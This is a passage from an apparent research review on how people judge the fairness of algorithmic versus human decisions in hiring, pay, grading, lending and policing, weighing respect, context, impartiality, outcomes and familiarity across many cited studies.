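This is hard to interpret because people barely distinguished between feeling respected and thinking the evaluation unbiased. The two ratings correlated at 0.81 in the fourth study, and statistical adjustment is less reliable when measures overlap that much. Individualized consideration was also no more closely related to respect (0.72) than to unbiasedness (0.73). The third study gives better evidence that respect and unbiasedness are distinct. There the correlation was 0.65, and among people who felt equally respected, those who read about the algorithm thought the report *less* biased. This is what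 one would expect if people consider algorithms neutral but object to them for some other reason.

The four studies don't establish that disrespect explains the reaction, because none measured whether people expected the evaluation to be wrong. The researchers measured individualized consideration by asking whether the evaluation "appropriately considers my individual characteristics". Newman and colleagues used a very similar question to measure decontextualization. A person could answer no to either question because they fear a mistaken verdict or because being overlooked hurts. The two theories therefore attribute the reaction to almost the same belief, but disagree about why that belief upsets people.

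### Complaints in people's own words

Rating scales that mention respect can prompt people to think about it. An earlier study, *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, by Reuben Binns and colleagues, let participants talk in their own words. It was published in 2018, shortly before new European rules gave people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. The researchers mainly studied how different explanations affect people's sense of justice.

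They invented cases in five settings: a personal loan, a promotion, car insurance priced with a sensor in the car, an overbooked flight that some passengers had to leave, and a bank account frozen on suspicion of money laundering. A computer made every decision, and every decision went against the person. In one case Sarah, aged 35 and with 17 years' driving experience, fails to qualify for the cheapest insurance. Participants saw either no explanation or one of four kinds:

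- Input influence: a list of factors such as age and night driving, with pluses and minuses for the effect of each.
- Sensitivity: what would have changed the result, such as doing no more than 10 per cent of her driving at night.
- Case-based: a similar past customer, Claire, who had an accident the following year.
- Demographic: figures for groups Sarah belongs to, for example that 29 per cent of female drivers qualified.

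Nineteen people in a small British city thought aloud as they worked through 15 cases each. Several found the decisions undignified. One said sarcastically that having a system refuse a promotion "really makes you feel like a valued employee". Another called the computer "rude" and thought its exact cut-offs were mean because they seemed arbitrary to her. Many objected to judging one person by what others had done. The participant whose complaint about a man being turned into a percentage appears in the paper's title also said that the decision took no account of the man's actual ability.

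Other comments were about missing facts. One participant pointed out that a past borrower might have defaulted because of a terminal illness. Some people took no offence. One approved of a loan refusal because the explanation showed what the applicant could do differently, and another thought it made no sense to morally judge a computer that just does what someone tells it to do.

In the first of two online studies that followed, 325 people each saw one kind of explanation or none, and the kind made little difference to their ratings. In the second, 65 people saw all four kinds for the same applicant and rated the case-based explanation as less fair, most consistently when compared with the sensitivity explanation. Perhaps Claire's story makes it too obvious that Sarah is being penalized for someone else's accident.

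Binns and colleagues did not include any human decisions, so their study can't show that a loan officer using the same statistics would have caused less offence. They also left out the standard questions about respectful treatment, partly because people in early tests found them hard to apply to a computer. Later researchers often cite the paper when discussing the indignity of algorithmic decisions, but the study did not measure indignity.

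Szafran and Bach (2024), in *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus*, analysed a far larger set of comments, 3,697 answers from a representative German online panel surveyed in July 2021. Each person read about a computer program that made or supported decisions in banking, hiring, criminal justice or unemployment services, rated how fair this was, and explained why. Szafran and Bach could classify 3,404 of the answers, and assigned each one up to five of 23 themes.

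The most common theme was human individuality, the view that everyone is different, so people can't be compared and what one person will do can't be predicted from what others did. It came up in 745 answers, about 22 per cent of those classified, and made up 17.1 per cent of all the themes recorded. Respondents also said that data can't capture a whole life (600 answers), that only a human should decide about a human (513), and that the people involved should talk to each other (388). Far fewer mentioned that algorithms make errors (40), that they lack transparency (25), or that past discrimination might carry over into the results (11).

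People in this survey clearly wanted someone to see them as individuals. It is harder to tell whether they wanted this for respect or for accuracy. In one typical answer in the individuality category, the respondent denied that people with similar experiences behave similarly, which is an objection to inaccurate predictions. Someone who asks for a conversation may want recognition, or may just want to explain an old debt. Complaints that the data were limited, distorted or out of date came up 1,077 times in total, more often than individuality did. However, some respondents who insisted on a human decider argued that only a person can approach another person with proper respect and understanding, which is close to the relational view.

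### Good news from a machine

*AI Decision Making with Dignity?* (Bankins, Formosa and colleagues, 2022) found almost the opposite of the expectation that, if an algorithm's decision is an insult, it hurts most when it is a rejection. In the study, 446 North American workers imagined decisions about hiring, training, work allocation, bonuses, promotion and dismissal. Either an AI or the worker's own manager decided, using the same kinds of data, and the news was either good or bad. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how respectfully the decision maker had treated them, and how far it had treated them like an object (dehumanization).

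| | Respectful treatment | Dehumanization |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news from AI | 2.92 | 3.62 |
| Bad news from manager | 3.06 | 3.05 |
| Good news from AI | 3.29 | 3.42 |
| Good news from manager | 3.88 | 2.53 |

The manager had a clear advantage of 0.59 points in respect over the AI when the news was good, but there was no detectable difference when it was bad. The relational model can explain this, because a promotion from a manager is a sign that someone who matters in the group thinks well of you, and a promotion from an algorithm is much weaker evidence of that. The problem may be more that algorithms can't express approval than that they insult people.

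Dehumanization followed a different pattern, as people rated the AI worse than the manager whether the news was good or bad. They felt more like objects when an AI gave them what they wanted than when a manager refused it, even though they thought the AI's decision was more respectful. Respect and dehumanization are evidently not the same thing. Some people may also have agreed that an algorithm treats them like an object simply because they thought that was accurate, and didn't much mind.

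Participants could also explain why they had or had not felt treated with dignity. After bad news from the AI, 17.8 per cent of the themes in their answers concerned wrong, irrelevant or missing data, compared with 6.8 per cent after bad news from a manager. Disrespect made up 7.9 per cent for the AI and 6.1 per cent for the manager. So even when Bankins and colleagues asked about dignity, the answers about the AI differed mostly in their concern with the quality of its information, along with the feeling that an AI should not be making the decision (14 per cent). About 13 per cent of the themes for the AI, whatever the news, were that it had neither respected nor disrespected anyone, often because people thought a machine could do neither.

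### Feeling like a part in a machine

Recent studies have shifted their focus from respect to organizational dehumanization, the belief that an organization treats people as tools or interchangeable parts. This shift fits the idea that people blame the organization rather than the software. *The Impact of Algorithmic Resume Screening on Applicants’ Perceptions*, a manuscript from late 2025, describes three experiments with 851 people in total. Participants read a job advertisement saying that either AI software or the human resources team would screen their CVs. The AI version raised expected dehumanization by 0.58 to 0.76 points on a 7-point scale.

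In two of the experiments, participants also learned whether they had been selected, and the effect did not detectably depend on the outcome. People who expected dehumanization found the employer less attractive, even after the researchers controlled for how fair they thought the selection process was. But the wording favoured the human team, which would carry out "an in-depth screening", while the software would "automatically select candidates". Some participants may have been reacting to this difference in thoroughness, and might have felt much the same about a recruiter who skimmed applications.

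Shin, Choi and Kim (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Human Resource Management (HRM)*, came closer to testing the relational model's prediction about belonging. They ran three experiments on promotions and performance reviews, with nearly 700 participants according to CUHK Business School's *Would you trust AI to decide your pay rise?*. AI involvement again increased dehumanization, and the increase was larger in workplaces with a collaborative climate. Choi says that in a collegial workplace, handing major decisions to AI "can feel like a betrayal". A theory based only on missing information does not obviously predict this, unless people think friendly workplaces have more context to lose.

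All of these participants were imagining their employer. Qiu, Cheng and Yi (2026), in *Perceived algorithmic evaluation and job satisfaction among older employees*, surveyed 223 staff aged 45 or over at Chinese financial firms that actually score them by computer. Those who felt more closely evaluated by algorithms reported more dehumanization a month later (r = 0.43), and those who felt more dehumanized were less satisfied with their jobs a month after that (r = −0.51). The survey can't show that the algorithms caused this, since heavily scored jobs may also have harsh sales targets. Dehumanization averaged only 2.09 out of 5 and job satisfaction 4.24, so most of these employees seem to live with algorithmic evaluation without feeling dehumanized.

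People whom a system repeatedly rejects may feel differently. In interviews for *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026), job seekers experienced disrespect and error together. They described instant rejections that left them feeling powerless and dehumanized. One complained that an algorithm had filtered applicants out before they could reach a human, the kind of exclusion the relational model concerns. Another worry was that "the bots" would not recognize a qualified candidate. Participants also believed that the software judged the layout and formatting of their applications, which a blind applicant may find hard to check.

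## The view that ignoring context can make a decision fairer

A manager who can adjust a sales score for sick leave can also adjust it because of charm, favouritism or prejudice. An employee who expects to lose out from that discretion may prefer a rule that gives everyone with the same scores the same total, even if the total misrepresents how some people performed that year.

This view is consistent with most of what Newman and colleagues found. People may well expect an algorithm to ignore context, and the disagreement is over whether they always mind. Jungmin Choi and Melody Chao point out in *For Me or Against Me?* that an algorithm's inability to weigh circumstances can make it seem rigid to some people and free of personal bias to others.

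### Fixed rules and broken legs

The case for fixed rules began as an argument about accuracy. Meehl's 1954 review covered about twenty studies, and in nearly all of them a simple formula predicted at least as well as the experts. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 such studies, mostly from medicine and psychology, and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Experts often did just as well, but they were clearly better in only a small minority of studies.

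The usual explanation is that a formula gives each fact the same weight every time. An expert may weigh the same fact differently at different times of day, or focus on one vivid detail and neglect several dull ones that predict better.

Meehl allowed an exception. If a formula gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight, and you then learn that the professor has just broken a leg, you should ignore the formula. A broken leg is too rare for the formula to include, and its effect on the trip is obvious.

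People often see exceptions where there are none. A formula that gives yes-or-no verdicts might be right in 80 cases out of 100. A reviewer who overrules it in five cases, all of them real exceptions where the formula was wrong, raises the number of correct verdicts to 85. Another reviewer finds something special about 30 people and overrules the formula for all of them, but has no skill at telling when it is wrong. About 24 of those 30 verdicts were right and are now wrong, and about 6 were wrong and are now right, so the total falls to 62. Overruling the formula improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the reviewer picks out.

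The sick leave in the bonus example is only partly a broken-leg case. It clearly matters, but it doesn't determine the right total, and it is common enough for the company to write into its rule in advance. A grieving employee's loss of confidence is harder to plan for and harder for a manager to judge correctly.

People sometimes outperform a fixed rule overall, not only in rare exceptional cases. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where either managers or an algorithm assigned cases to analysts. Replacing the managers with the algorithm lowered the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. The managers had used their discretion to match cases to analysts, and the algorithm evidently did not reproduce what they knew. The experiment tested one algorithm for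 allocating work, so it doesn't overturn the research on prediction.

None of this shows that people find fixed rules fair. The argument about fairness depends on two of Leventhal's other rules, consistency and bias suppression, and on whether people think algorithms follow them better than humans do.

### When ignoring the person looks like a merit

Andrea Bonezzi and Massimiliano Ostinelli stated this view most directly in *Can Algorithms Legitimize Discrimination?* (2021). They found that people were less likely to see bias in decisions that left women or racial minorities worse off when an algorithm, rather than a human, had made them. They argue that this is because people believe algorithms decontextualize, applying rules blindly regardless of who the person is. Where discrimination is possible, that belief makes an algorithm look more even-handed than a human.

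Newman and colleagues use almost the same word to describe a defect. The two findings are compatible because a decision maker can take many things about a person into account. Someone returning to work after raising children may want a recruiter to understand the gap in their CV but not to make assumptions about parents. A recruiter with discretion can do either, so whether the applicant would prefer a rule that ignores the gap presumably depends on which they expect.

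There is strong evidence that people consider AI more impartial than humans. In the first experiment in *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed*, Marius Claudy, Karl Aquino and Maja Graso asked 118 people to imagine applying to two companies. At one, an experienced manager would decide using personal judgement. At the other, an AI program would decide using large amounts of data. On a slider from −10 (the human is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is more impartial), the average answer was 4.18 (d = 0.81).

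Yet 76.7 per cent wanted the human to decide about them. They also thought the human gave them a better chance of getting the job. One participant complained that a machine "doesn't take into account my charm". Of the minority who chose the AI, 93 per cent did so because they thought it less biased. Most people therefore recognized the AI's impartiality but still preferred the human, at least when they had no particular reason to fear the manager.

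### Who expects a biased human

Preferences change a good deal once people have a reason. In their second experiment, Claudy and colleagues told 369 people that a human decision maker favoured certain characteristics, such as a particular race, gender or social class, and that the alternative was a program that ignored them. Participants were told that they had these characteristics, told that they lacked them, or left unsure. A third experiment asked 318 people to imagine being a retail manager whom others in the industry either respected or looked down on, and to choose between an AI interviewer and a human one.

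Pethig and Kroenung (2022), in *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, varied the gender of the human evaluator. In their first study, unemployed Americans chose whether an algorithm or a research assistant would rate their job prospects, and were offered a 50-cent bonus if they were rated above another participant. In the second, participants imagined applying for a dream job. The table gives the share of people who chose the algorithm.

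| | Human likely to favour them | Human likely to disfavour them |
|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed*, stated bias | 37% | 81% |
| *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed*, status in the industry | 19% | 41% |
| Pethig and Kroenung, unemployed women | 39% (woman evaluates) | 66% (man evaluates) |
| Pethig and Kroenung, women applying for a job | 25% (woman evaluates) | 46% (man evaluates) |

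The pattern is consistent, but it is mostly evidence about strategy, because in every row except the second, the question or the bonus encouraged people to pick whichever evaluator would give them the better result. A woman who avoids a male evaluator may think he is unfair, or may only expect a worse result from him. The most interesting result may be that 37 per cent of people in the first row chose an impartial program even though the human's bias would have helped them. Some may value impartiality for its own sake, and others may not have trusted the bias to work in their favour.

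Fear of bias doesn't always outweigh the preference for humans. Most of the retail managers whom others looked down on still chose a human interviewer. But when Claudy and colleagues left people unsure which way the human would be biased, 63 per cent preferred the AI.

The gender result needs some caution. In their second study, Pethig and Kroenung recruited 200 more people after finding no significant difference in the original sample. Checking a result before deciding to collect more data makes a chance finding more likely, although the final difference was fairly clear. Men also chose the algorithm more often when the human was a woman, by about 10 percentage points in each study. The difference for women was more than 20 points when the human was a man, but the samples are too small to be confident that women and men differ in this respect.

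In the third study, 288 women rated how objective they expected each evaluator to be on an 11-point scale. They rated the algorithm 0.60 points higher than a male manager and 0.27 points lower than a female one. A difference of this size would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time. If the difference is real, how impartial people think an algorithm is compared with a human depends on which human they have in mind.

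This could explain why Newman and colleagues found no sign that women or ethnic minorities reacted differently in their university experiment. The employees in that experiment read about a "Human Resources Team" with no stated gender or race, so nothing suggested that the team might be prejudiced against them. The same explanation fits a 2022 Pew survey cited in *For Me or Against Me?*. Among Americans who considered racial and ethnic bias a problem in hiring and performance evaluation, 54 per cent thought more use of AI would make things fairer and 13 per cent thought it would make things worse.

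The kind of assessment also matters. Shi, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based employee selection in tourism and hospitality*, found across four experiments that applicants generally considered human recruiters more just than AI. But women favoured AI for screening CVs, while men were more receptive to it for interviews. The idea that women expect more bias from humans would not by itself predict the finding about interviews.

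### Warehouse lists and student marks

The strongest evidence that people can find an algorithm fairer comes from a workplace experiment. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) reports a 15-day experiment in an Alibaba warehouse in China, where workers collect listed items from the shelves. Half of the workers received their lists from a person. The other half scanned a barcode to get theirs from a machine that seemed to use an algorithm, but the same rule assigned the lists in both groups.

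Workers rated the algorithmic assignment as fairer by about one standard deviation. This effect is roughly twice the size of the one in the first experiment by Newman and colleagues, and in the opposite direction. The workers also collected items 15.6 to 17.9 per cent faster. The difference lasted beyond the first day, and the researchers replicated the main results with other warehouse workers. People in the United States who only imagined the job also thought the algorithm was fairer.

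The first experiment had only 50 workers, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*, so the size of the effect is uncertain even though they completed nearly 4,500 lists. Workers at this warehouse normally took a printed list from a pile on a table, the article reports, so the person handing out lists was new to them. Without a group that kept using the pile, it is hard to know whether they resented a new supervisor more than they admired an algorithm.

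Still, the result makes sense if discretion is the problem. A warehouse list is a set of items to fetch, and very little about a worker should affect which list they get. Someone handing out the lists can do little good by considering a worker's circumstances, but can easily do harm by "playing favorites", a worry that Olin Blog (2021) mentions in its account of the experiment. Workers have much more to gain from having their circumstances considered in a promotion decision.

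Workers who like an algorithm for assigning tasks may not want one to evaluate them. In another field experiment, *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, AI gave employees feedback on their performance. The quality of the feedback raised productivity, but telling employees that it came from AI lowered productivity. The experiment measured output, not fairness, so it is only suggestive evidence of this.

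Students are a harder case for any simple division between tasks. Chai, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Grading by AI makes me feel fairer?*, asked 172 Chinese undergraduates to rate an AI and a teacher as graders, from 1 to 7, in three situations:

| | AI | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken English test | 5.60 | 5.30 |
| Performance in class during the term | 5.40 | 4.78 |
| Final paper | 5.48 | 5.20 |

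The AI had the largest lead in marking performance in class, where one might expect a teacher's knowledge of the students to matter most, but where a teacher also has the most room to reward a favourite. Chai and colleagues did not test whether students were worried about favouritism. Their second study, with 149 students, found that students' belief that the AI was more transparent accounted for much or all of its lead.

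Their transparency scale includes statements such as "The teacher/AI algorithm relies on more useful information". Newman and colleagues say people believe nearly the opposite about algorithms. These students may have considered the AI fairer because they imagined it would notice more about them than a busy teacher does. For the final paper, the published figures imply that students who rated the AI and the teacher equally on this scale would have rated the teacher about half a point fairer. The study is therefore good evidence that AI can seem fairer, but it gives little support to the idea that ignoring context is the reason.

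Zhang, Fan and Qi (2026), in *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?*, found the reverse among 250 younger students, aged about 13, in Henan, China. The students imagined getting 6 out of 10 for their mathematics homework and rated the mark as fairer when it came from their regular teacher than when it came from an AI (3.58 versus 2.99 out of 5). Marking mathematics leaves little room for personal qualities, so a routine task is evidently not enough to make an algorithm seem fairer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that children of this age are attached to their teachers and have little experience of being assessed by software. They gave each version of the scenario to one whole class, so the gap could partly reflect how those classes felt about their own teachers.

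### Bad news from something without feelings

People may also value an algorithm's disregard for context most when a decision goes against them. In all six experiments in *For Me or Against Me?*, with 2,794 participants in total, people judged AI fairer than a human after an unfavorable decision. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being an employee who caused a car accident by speeding on the way to cover a colleague's shift. Covering the shift was a mitigating circumstance that an algorithm might miss, yet those who read that they had lost their job still judged the AI fairer than the manager.

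However, participants read that both the AI and the manager would consider the employee's previous behaviour at work, so they had no reason to think the AI was ignoring that history altogether. Choi and Chao also measured fairness by asking how "fair", "impartial" and lacking in bias the decision maker was. Two of those three items are about impartiality, the quality on which people rate AI most highly. A scale measuring whether the decision rested on complete information might have favoured the manager. These results may conflict with those of Newman and colleagues partly because the questions emphasized different rules of Leventhal's.

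The fourth experiment tested why AI seemed fairer. Students played a dot-clicking game, and either an AI or a research assistant supposedly assessed their practice round. Everyone learned that they had failed and had to play five more rounds. They rated the AI as more objective and less emotional than the assistant, but in the mediation analysis only its lack of emotion accounted for the higher fairness ratings. On the relational view, the same trait would make an algorithm seem less fair. But an algorithm that can't express approval also can't dislike the person it judges, which may be why Bankins and colleagues found that the manager's advantage in respect disappeared when the news was bad.

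If people value AI for its impartiality, doubts about that impartiality should make it seem less fair. The last experiment tested this by giving some of its 1,092 participants a paragraph explaining that algorithms can learn the biases of past managers. Choi and Chao conclude that this reminder removed the AI's advantage. Their analysis does not quite establish that, because the coding they describe compares each group with the average of all three groups rather than with the human-manager group. The published coefficients imply that participants rated the AI 0.29 points fairer than the manager without the reminder and 0.16 points fairer with it. The reminder may have cut the advantage by about half, but chance could also explain the change.

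An impersonal rejection may also be easier to live with. *Why Always Me?* (Arlinghaus, Schedler and Maier, 2025) compared people's reactions to having an online job application rejected by a human or by an algorithm. Those rejected by a human brooded over it more (d = 0.51), blamed themselves more (d = 0.46), and more often concluded that their application was weak or that they were worse than other candidates. Those rejected by an algorithm more often blamed a mismatch, such as being better suited to a different task. There was no clear difference in how the two groups felt at the time.

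The relational view holds that being overlooked harms people. In this study it seems to have protected them, because a decision maker that never really considered them has not judged them inadequate. However, the study measured coping, not fairness, and people can cope well with a decision they consider unfair. Coping easily can also become resignation, which Chao and Choi, in an article for managers, call the main danger of AI decisions. They argue that people who assume a decision is impartial have less reason to question or appeal it.

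## The view that context is not the main cause

When an algorithm denies an employee a bonus, the employee may complain that it ignored three months of sick leave. The complaint can be sincere even if the decision felt unfair for other reasons. The employee wanted the money, may doubt that software can judge performance at all, and may never have had an algorithm judge their work before. They may also cite missing context because it is a more respectable reason than disappointment.

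On this view, people may well believe that algorithms overlook circumstances, but this has little effect on how fair they find a decision. They respond mainly to the outcome, the kind of task, unfamiliarity or doubts about accuracy, and mention context afterwards when asked to explain their judgement.

### A modest and uneven gap

The difference in perceived fairness between algorithmic and human decisions appears to be small. The average that Moritz and colleagues report for personnel decisions combines many kinds of reaction, but Moritz's dissertation, *Four essays on reactions to algorithmic decision-making and their boundary conditions* (2025), gives separate figures for fairness. The correlation between having an algorithm decide and perceived procedural justice was −.14. If the groups are equal in size, this corresponds to a d of about −0.28, which means that a randomly chosen person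 who read about a human decision would give a higher fairness rating than a randomly chosen person who read about an algorithmic one about 58% of the time. Correcting for studies that may have gone unpublished shrinks the correlation to −.11.

The correlations for procedural justice also vary widely around the average, with a standard deviation of about .20 even after allowing for chance. If they follow a bell curve, roughly a quarter of comparisons would favour the algorithm. More of this variation is within studies than between them, so the exact question or scenario seems to matter at least as much as who ran the research.

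Moritz and colleagues could explain only some of the variation. Reactions did not differ detectably with participants' average age, the share of women, or whether each participant saw one decision maker or both. Whether the scenario mentioned AI, an algorithm or automation also made no clear difference. Reactions to the system itself, which include fairness, did not differ significantly between countries, but reactions to the employer did. These were negative in the United States (−.21) and Germany (−.14) and positive in India (.13), though the Indian estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

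Findings are less consistent outside personnel decisions. Starke and colleagues found fourteen studies that compared the fairness of human and algorithmic decisions, and call the results ambiguous. Humans seemed fairer in several studies of criminal justice and hiring, algorithms seemed fairer in a few others, and some studies found no difference. In one experiment with German and American participants, algorithms scored higher for consistency and humans for personableness, so measuring only one of these qualities would have shown a clear advantage for one or the other. A general belief that algorithms ignore context can't alone explain these mixed results.

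### Getting the desired result

People's own outcomes strongly affect how fair they consider an algorithm. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested this with 579 American workers on Mechanical Turk. The site gives some workers a Master qualification, which gives them access to tasks that often pay better. The researchers told participants that the site was trying out a new algorithm to award the qualification, asked for their worker IDs, and showed each of them a random pass or fail.

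Receiving a fail lowered perceived fairness by 1.04 points on a 7-point scale, a d of about 0.7. Participants had also seen the algorithm's error rates for different groups. When these were very unequal, for example 2.6 per cent for men and 10.7 per cent for women, participants rated fairness only about 0.4 points lower than when they were nearly equal.

Some of the reaction to failing is reasonable. Most participants expected to pass, so a fail looked like a mistake, and one of the six fairness items was about whether the process would make mistakes. But even participants who expected to fail considered the algorithm fairer when it passed them.

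Some participants read that staff would then consider the algorithm's decision case by case. If people mainly want someone to look at their circumstances, this should have helped. It raised ratings by 0.09 points, with a confidence interval from about −0.13 to 0.31, so any average benefit was small compared with the effect of passing.

Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, also found that outcomes mattered most, in a nearly representative sample of 929 Germans. Participants entered their preferences and other details, and an AI then supposedly divided work tasks, working-time arrangements, allotment gardens and kindergarten places among them and 40 other people. Each participant got their preferred option in half of the cases. Getting it was the strongest single predictor of perceived fairness, and it affected ratings of the procedure as well as the result. Participants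 knew that the AI's decisions would not really affect them, so the finding does not depend on a real loss.

Outcomes affect perceived fairness even among bystanders. In *Artificial fairness?*, an experiment on police decisions with 642 participants, the published averages imply that a successful outcome raised perceived fairness by about 0.21 points, while having a human decide raised it by only 0.07. The scale had a standard deviation of roughly 0.75.

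However, none of this explains why people rate algorithms below humans. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Esch and colleagues included a purely human decision. And if the outcome affects ratings equally whoever decides, it can't account for the difference between humans and algorithms. Suppose people who get a bonus rate a manager's decision 5.0 and an algorithm's 4.7, while people who don't get one rate them 4.0 and 3.7. The bonus raises both ratings by a full point, but the gap between manager and algorithm is 0.3 in both groups.

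Outcomes could still produce a gap in perceived fairness if people expect worse ones from an algorithm, as participants in the first experiment by Claudy and colleagues did on average. This expectation might lower an algorithm's fairness ratings whenever a scenario doesn't state the outcome, which was the case for the scenario in the university experiment by Newman and colleagues.

The size of the gap can also depend on the outcome. In *For Me or Against Me?*, Choi and Chao found that AI seemed fairer than a manager after bad news. They argue that people who get what they want have little reason to examine who decided, while people who don't start looking for flaws in the decision maker. This fits the idea that people find reasons for their judgments afterwards, but in those experiments the search for flaws hurt the manager more than the AI.

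*Thumbs Up or Down* reports eleven studies of consumers, who reacted less positively when an algorithm accepted them than when a human did. The difference was smaller for rejections. The paper's explanation is that people can more easily take credit for an acceptance when it comes from a human. Missing information is not part of this explanation, although people may find it easier to take credit because they assume the human looked at them more closely. The two sets of experiments also measured different things, and a person can be less pleased by an algorithm's approval but still consider it fair.

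### Doubts about accuracy

If people rate algorithms lower because they expect more errors, telling them the error rates should remove the difference in ratings. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, tested this in a conjoint experiment with about 9,000 people in the United States. Respondents compared pairs of decision makers who decided either which defendants to release before trial or which applicants should get a loan. Each pair consisted of two humans, two algorithms, or one of each.

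Each profile gave a crime rate for defendants released by mistake, or a default rate for loans. It also gave the rates at which the decision maker wrongly jailed white and minority defendants, or wrongly refused loans to white and minority applicants. These figures substantially affected respondents' choices. A crime rate 10 percentage points lower made respondents about 11 points more likely to choose a decision maker, and a default rate 5 points lower made them more than 20 points more likely. Respondents gave these figures about the same weight whether they were judging humans or algorithms.

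When performance was equal, respondents on average still preferred humans. Doubts about accuracy therefore can't easily explain the whole preference, unless respondents didn't believe the performance figures. They may also have accepted the figures but thought a low overall error rate would do little to reassure someone with unusual circumstances. In that case, the preference would be partly about context.

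Respondents varied a good deal in their preference for humans. In the extended abstract of their study, Bansak and Paulson report that people hold very different beliefs about which kind of decision maker performs better, but want similar performance from both. A large group could therefore prefer the algorithm even if people prefer humans on average. The experiment asked people to choose a decision maker and rate its performance, not to judge whether its procedure was fair. They answered as members of the public, and the judge or bank was not deciding a case of their own.

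### Unfamiliarity

Newman and colleagues found that people consider a process fairer when it seems more typical. If unfamiliarity is the main problem, people who know more about computers should object less. Wang and colleagues found some support for this, as participants with low computer literacy rated the algorithm 0.29 points less fair than those with high literacy. But the study didn't include a human decision for comparison, so we can't tell whether these participants distrusted algorithms or would have rated any procedure lower.

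Other evidence on knowledge is mixed. Starke and colleagues describe one study in which people with more programming knowledge considered algorithms less fair, and another in which people who knew more considered them fairer. This isn't too surprising, because learning about algorithms can dispel vague suspicion but also reveal real faults. A programmer may know that a system can combine sales figures with sick leave, and also how often companies don't program it to do so.

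The personnel studies offer a weak comparison between people who use these systems and people who are subject to them. Across all reactions, the correlation was −.07 for human resources professionals, −.13 for employees and −.14 for applicants, according to Moritz. The differences between these groups were not statistically significant. Even if the differences are real, familiarity may not explain them, because professionals can also use an algorithm as a tool and usually have less to lose from its decision than applicants do.

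### Rejections without a gap

Most experiments ask people to imagine a decision, but Cameron Piercy and Rebecca Baumler put nearly 250 people through an online application exercise and accepted or rejected them for a role they wanted. According to the University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* (2025), participants seemed to find the decision equally fair whether a hiring manager, an algorithm, or a manager using an algorithm made it.

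This result is useful because participants had gone through the application themselves, but the study was small. If the three groups were about equal in size, the experiment would have detected a gap of d = 0.28 between the manager and the algorithm less than half the time. The result makes a large gap unlikely under those conditions, but the study could easily have missed an average one.

A gap did appear when the researchers tried to reassure some participants by telling them that the decision maker had made 1,000 hiring decisions and was known to be unbiased. Compared with no reassurance, this made the manager seem fairer and the algorithm less fair. Newman and colleagues found a similar pattern in their interview experiment. They detected no gap when students knew only who would score them, but a clear one when students also read the criteria. Perhaps people have no strong view of an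 algorithm until they read a detail that makes them think about what it can do.

Piercy suggests that people think "Only a human could truly get me", which is close to the context view. He may be right, but the claim participants rejected was about bias. They may simply have found that claim implausible or wondered why the employer needed to make it.

Zhang and colleagues describe another case in which very little information changed people's reactions. Undergraduates could not reliably tell whether an AI or a person had marked their essays, but they lost confidence in the marks when they learned that an AI had given them. The source of the marks mattered, but the result does not show why. A sceptic can argue that the students reacted to the label and would have found reasons later. Alternatively, the label may have led them to assume that the AI had missed something in their essays.

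### Why the kind of task matters

In 2018, Min Kyung Lee found that people objected to algorithms for hiring but not for scheduling. Lee's explanation was that hiring seems to require human skills and scheduling only mechanical ones. Wang and colleagues report that Lee's participants also attributed a manager's fairness to authority, and an algorithm's to efficiency and objectivity. The experiment predates ChatGPT by several years, so it is now mostly of historical interest as a guide to which tasks people would give to a machine.

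The general idea has better support. Before learning the AI's decision, participants in the German allocation study rated each task, such as allocating kindergarten places, from 0 (entirely human) to 100 (entirely mechanical). The more mechanical a task seemed to them, the fairer they considered the AI's procedure and its result. But ratings of the same task varied much more between participants (a standard deviation of 27 or more) than the average ratings varied between the four tasks (from 44 to 50).

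Esch and colleagues present very strong statistical evidence that people who see tasks as more mechanical also rate AI as fairer. This link is harder to interpret because someone who is enthusiastic about automation may do both, without either opinion causing the other. The strength of the evidence also does not show that the effect is large.

Comparisons between tasks are less consistent. Moritz and colleagues expected people to object less to algorithms that screen CVs than to algorithms that conduct interviews or decide on career development. The correlations were −.15 for screening, −.17 for interviews and −.18 for career development, and did not differ significantly, though all three are personnel tasks. Starke and colleagues describe a study of decisions in the media, health and justice. Participants considered algorithms fairer than humans for high-impact health and justice decisions,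 where one might expect the strongest demand for human judgement.

Defenders of the context view can reply that the kind of task matters because of context, since a task may seem to need a human when the right decision depends on circumstances. For example, a manager would use intuition, which Lee's participants thought algorithms lacked, to decide how far a bad year reflects an illness. A 2021 study by Rosanna Nagtegaal, which Starke and colleagues summarize, connects task and context more directly. People considered humans fairer for complex decisions because algorithms did not account for particular circumstances, but algorithms fairer for simple decisions because humans are subjective.

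According to MIT Sloan, the meta-analysis by Xin Qin and colleagues found that people tend to prefer AI for tasks such as predicting a product's sales and estimating the period of a painting, neither of which involves anyone's personal circumstances. But doubts about AI's competence were also enough to put people off it, so context can be a cause of the reaction without being the main one.

The police experiment is also evidence against this reply. Judging by the averages in *Artificial fairness?*, people rated the algorithm about 0.25 points less fair than a human when the decision concerned an area, but about 0.11 points fairer when it concerned an individual. The advantage in individual cases could be due to chance, but if people mainly feared that algorithms ignore personal circumstances, the algorithm should have scored worse in those cases.

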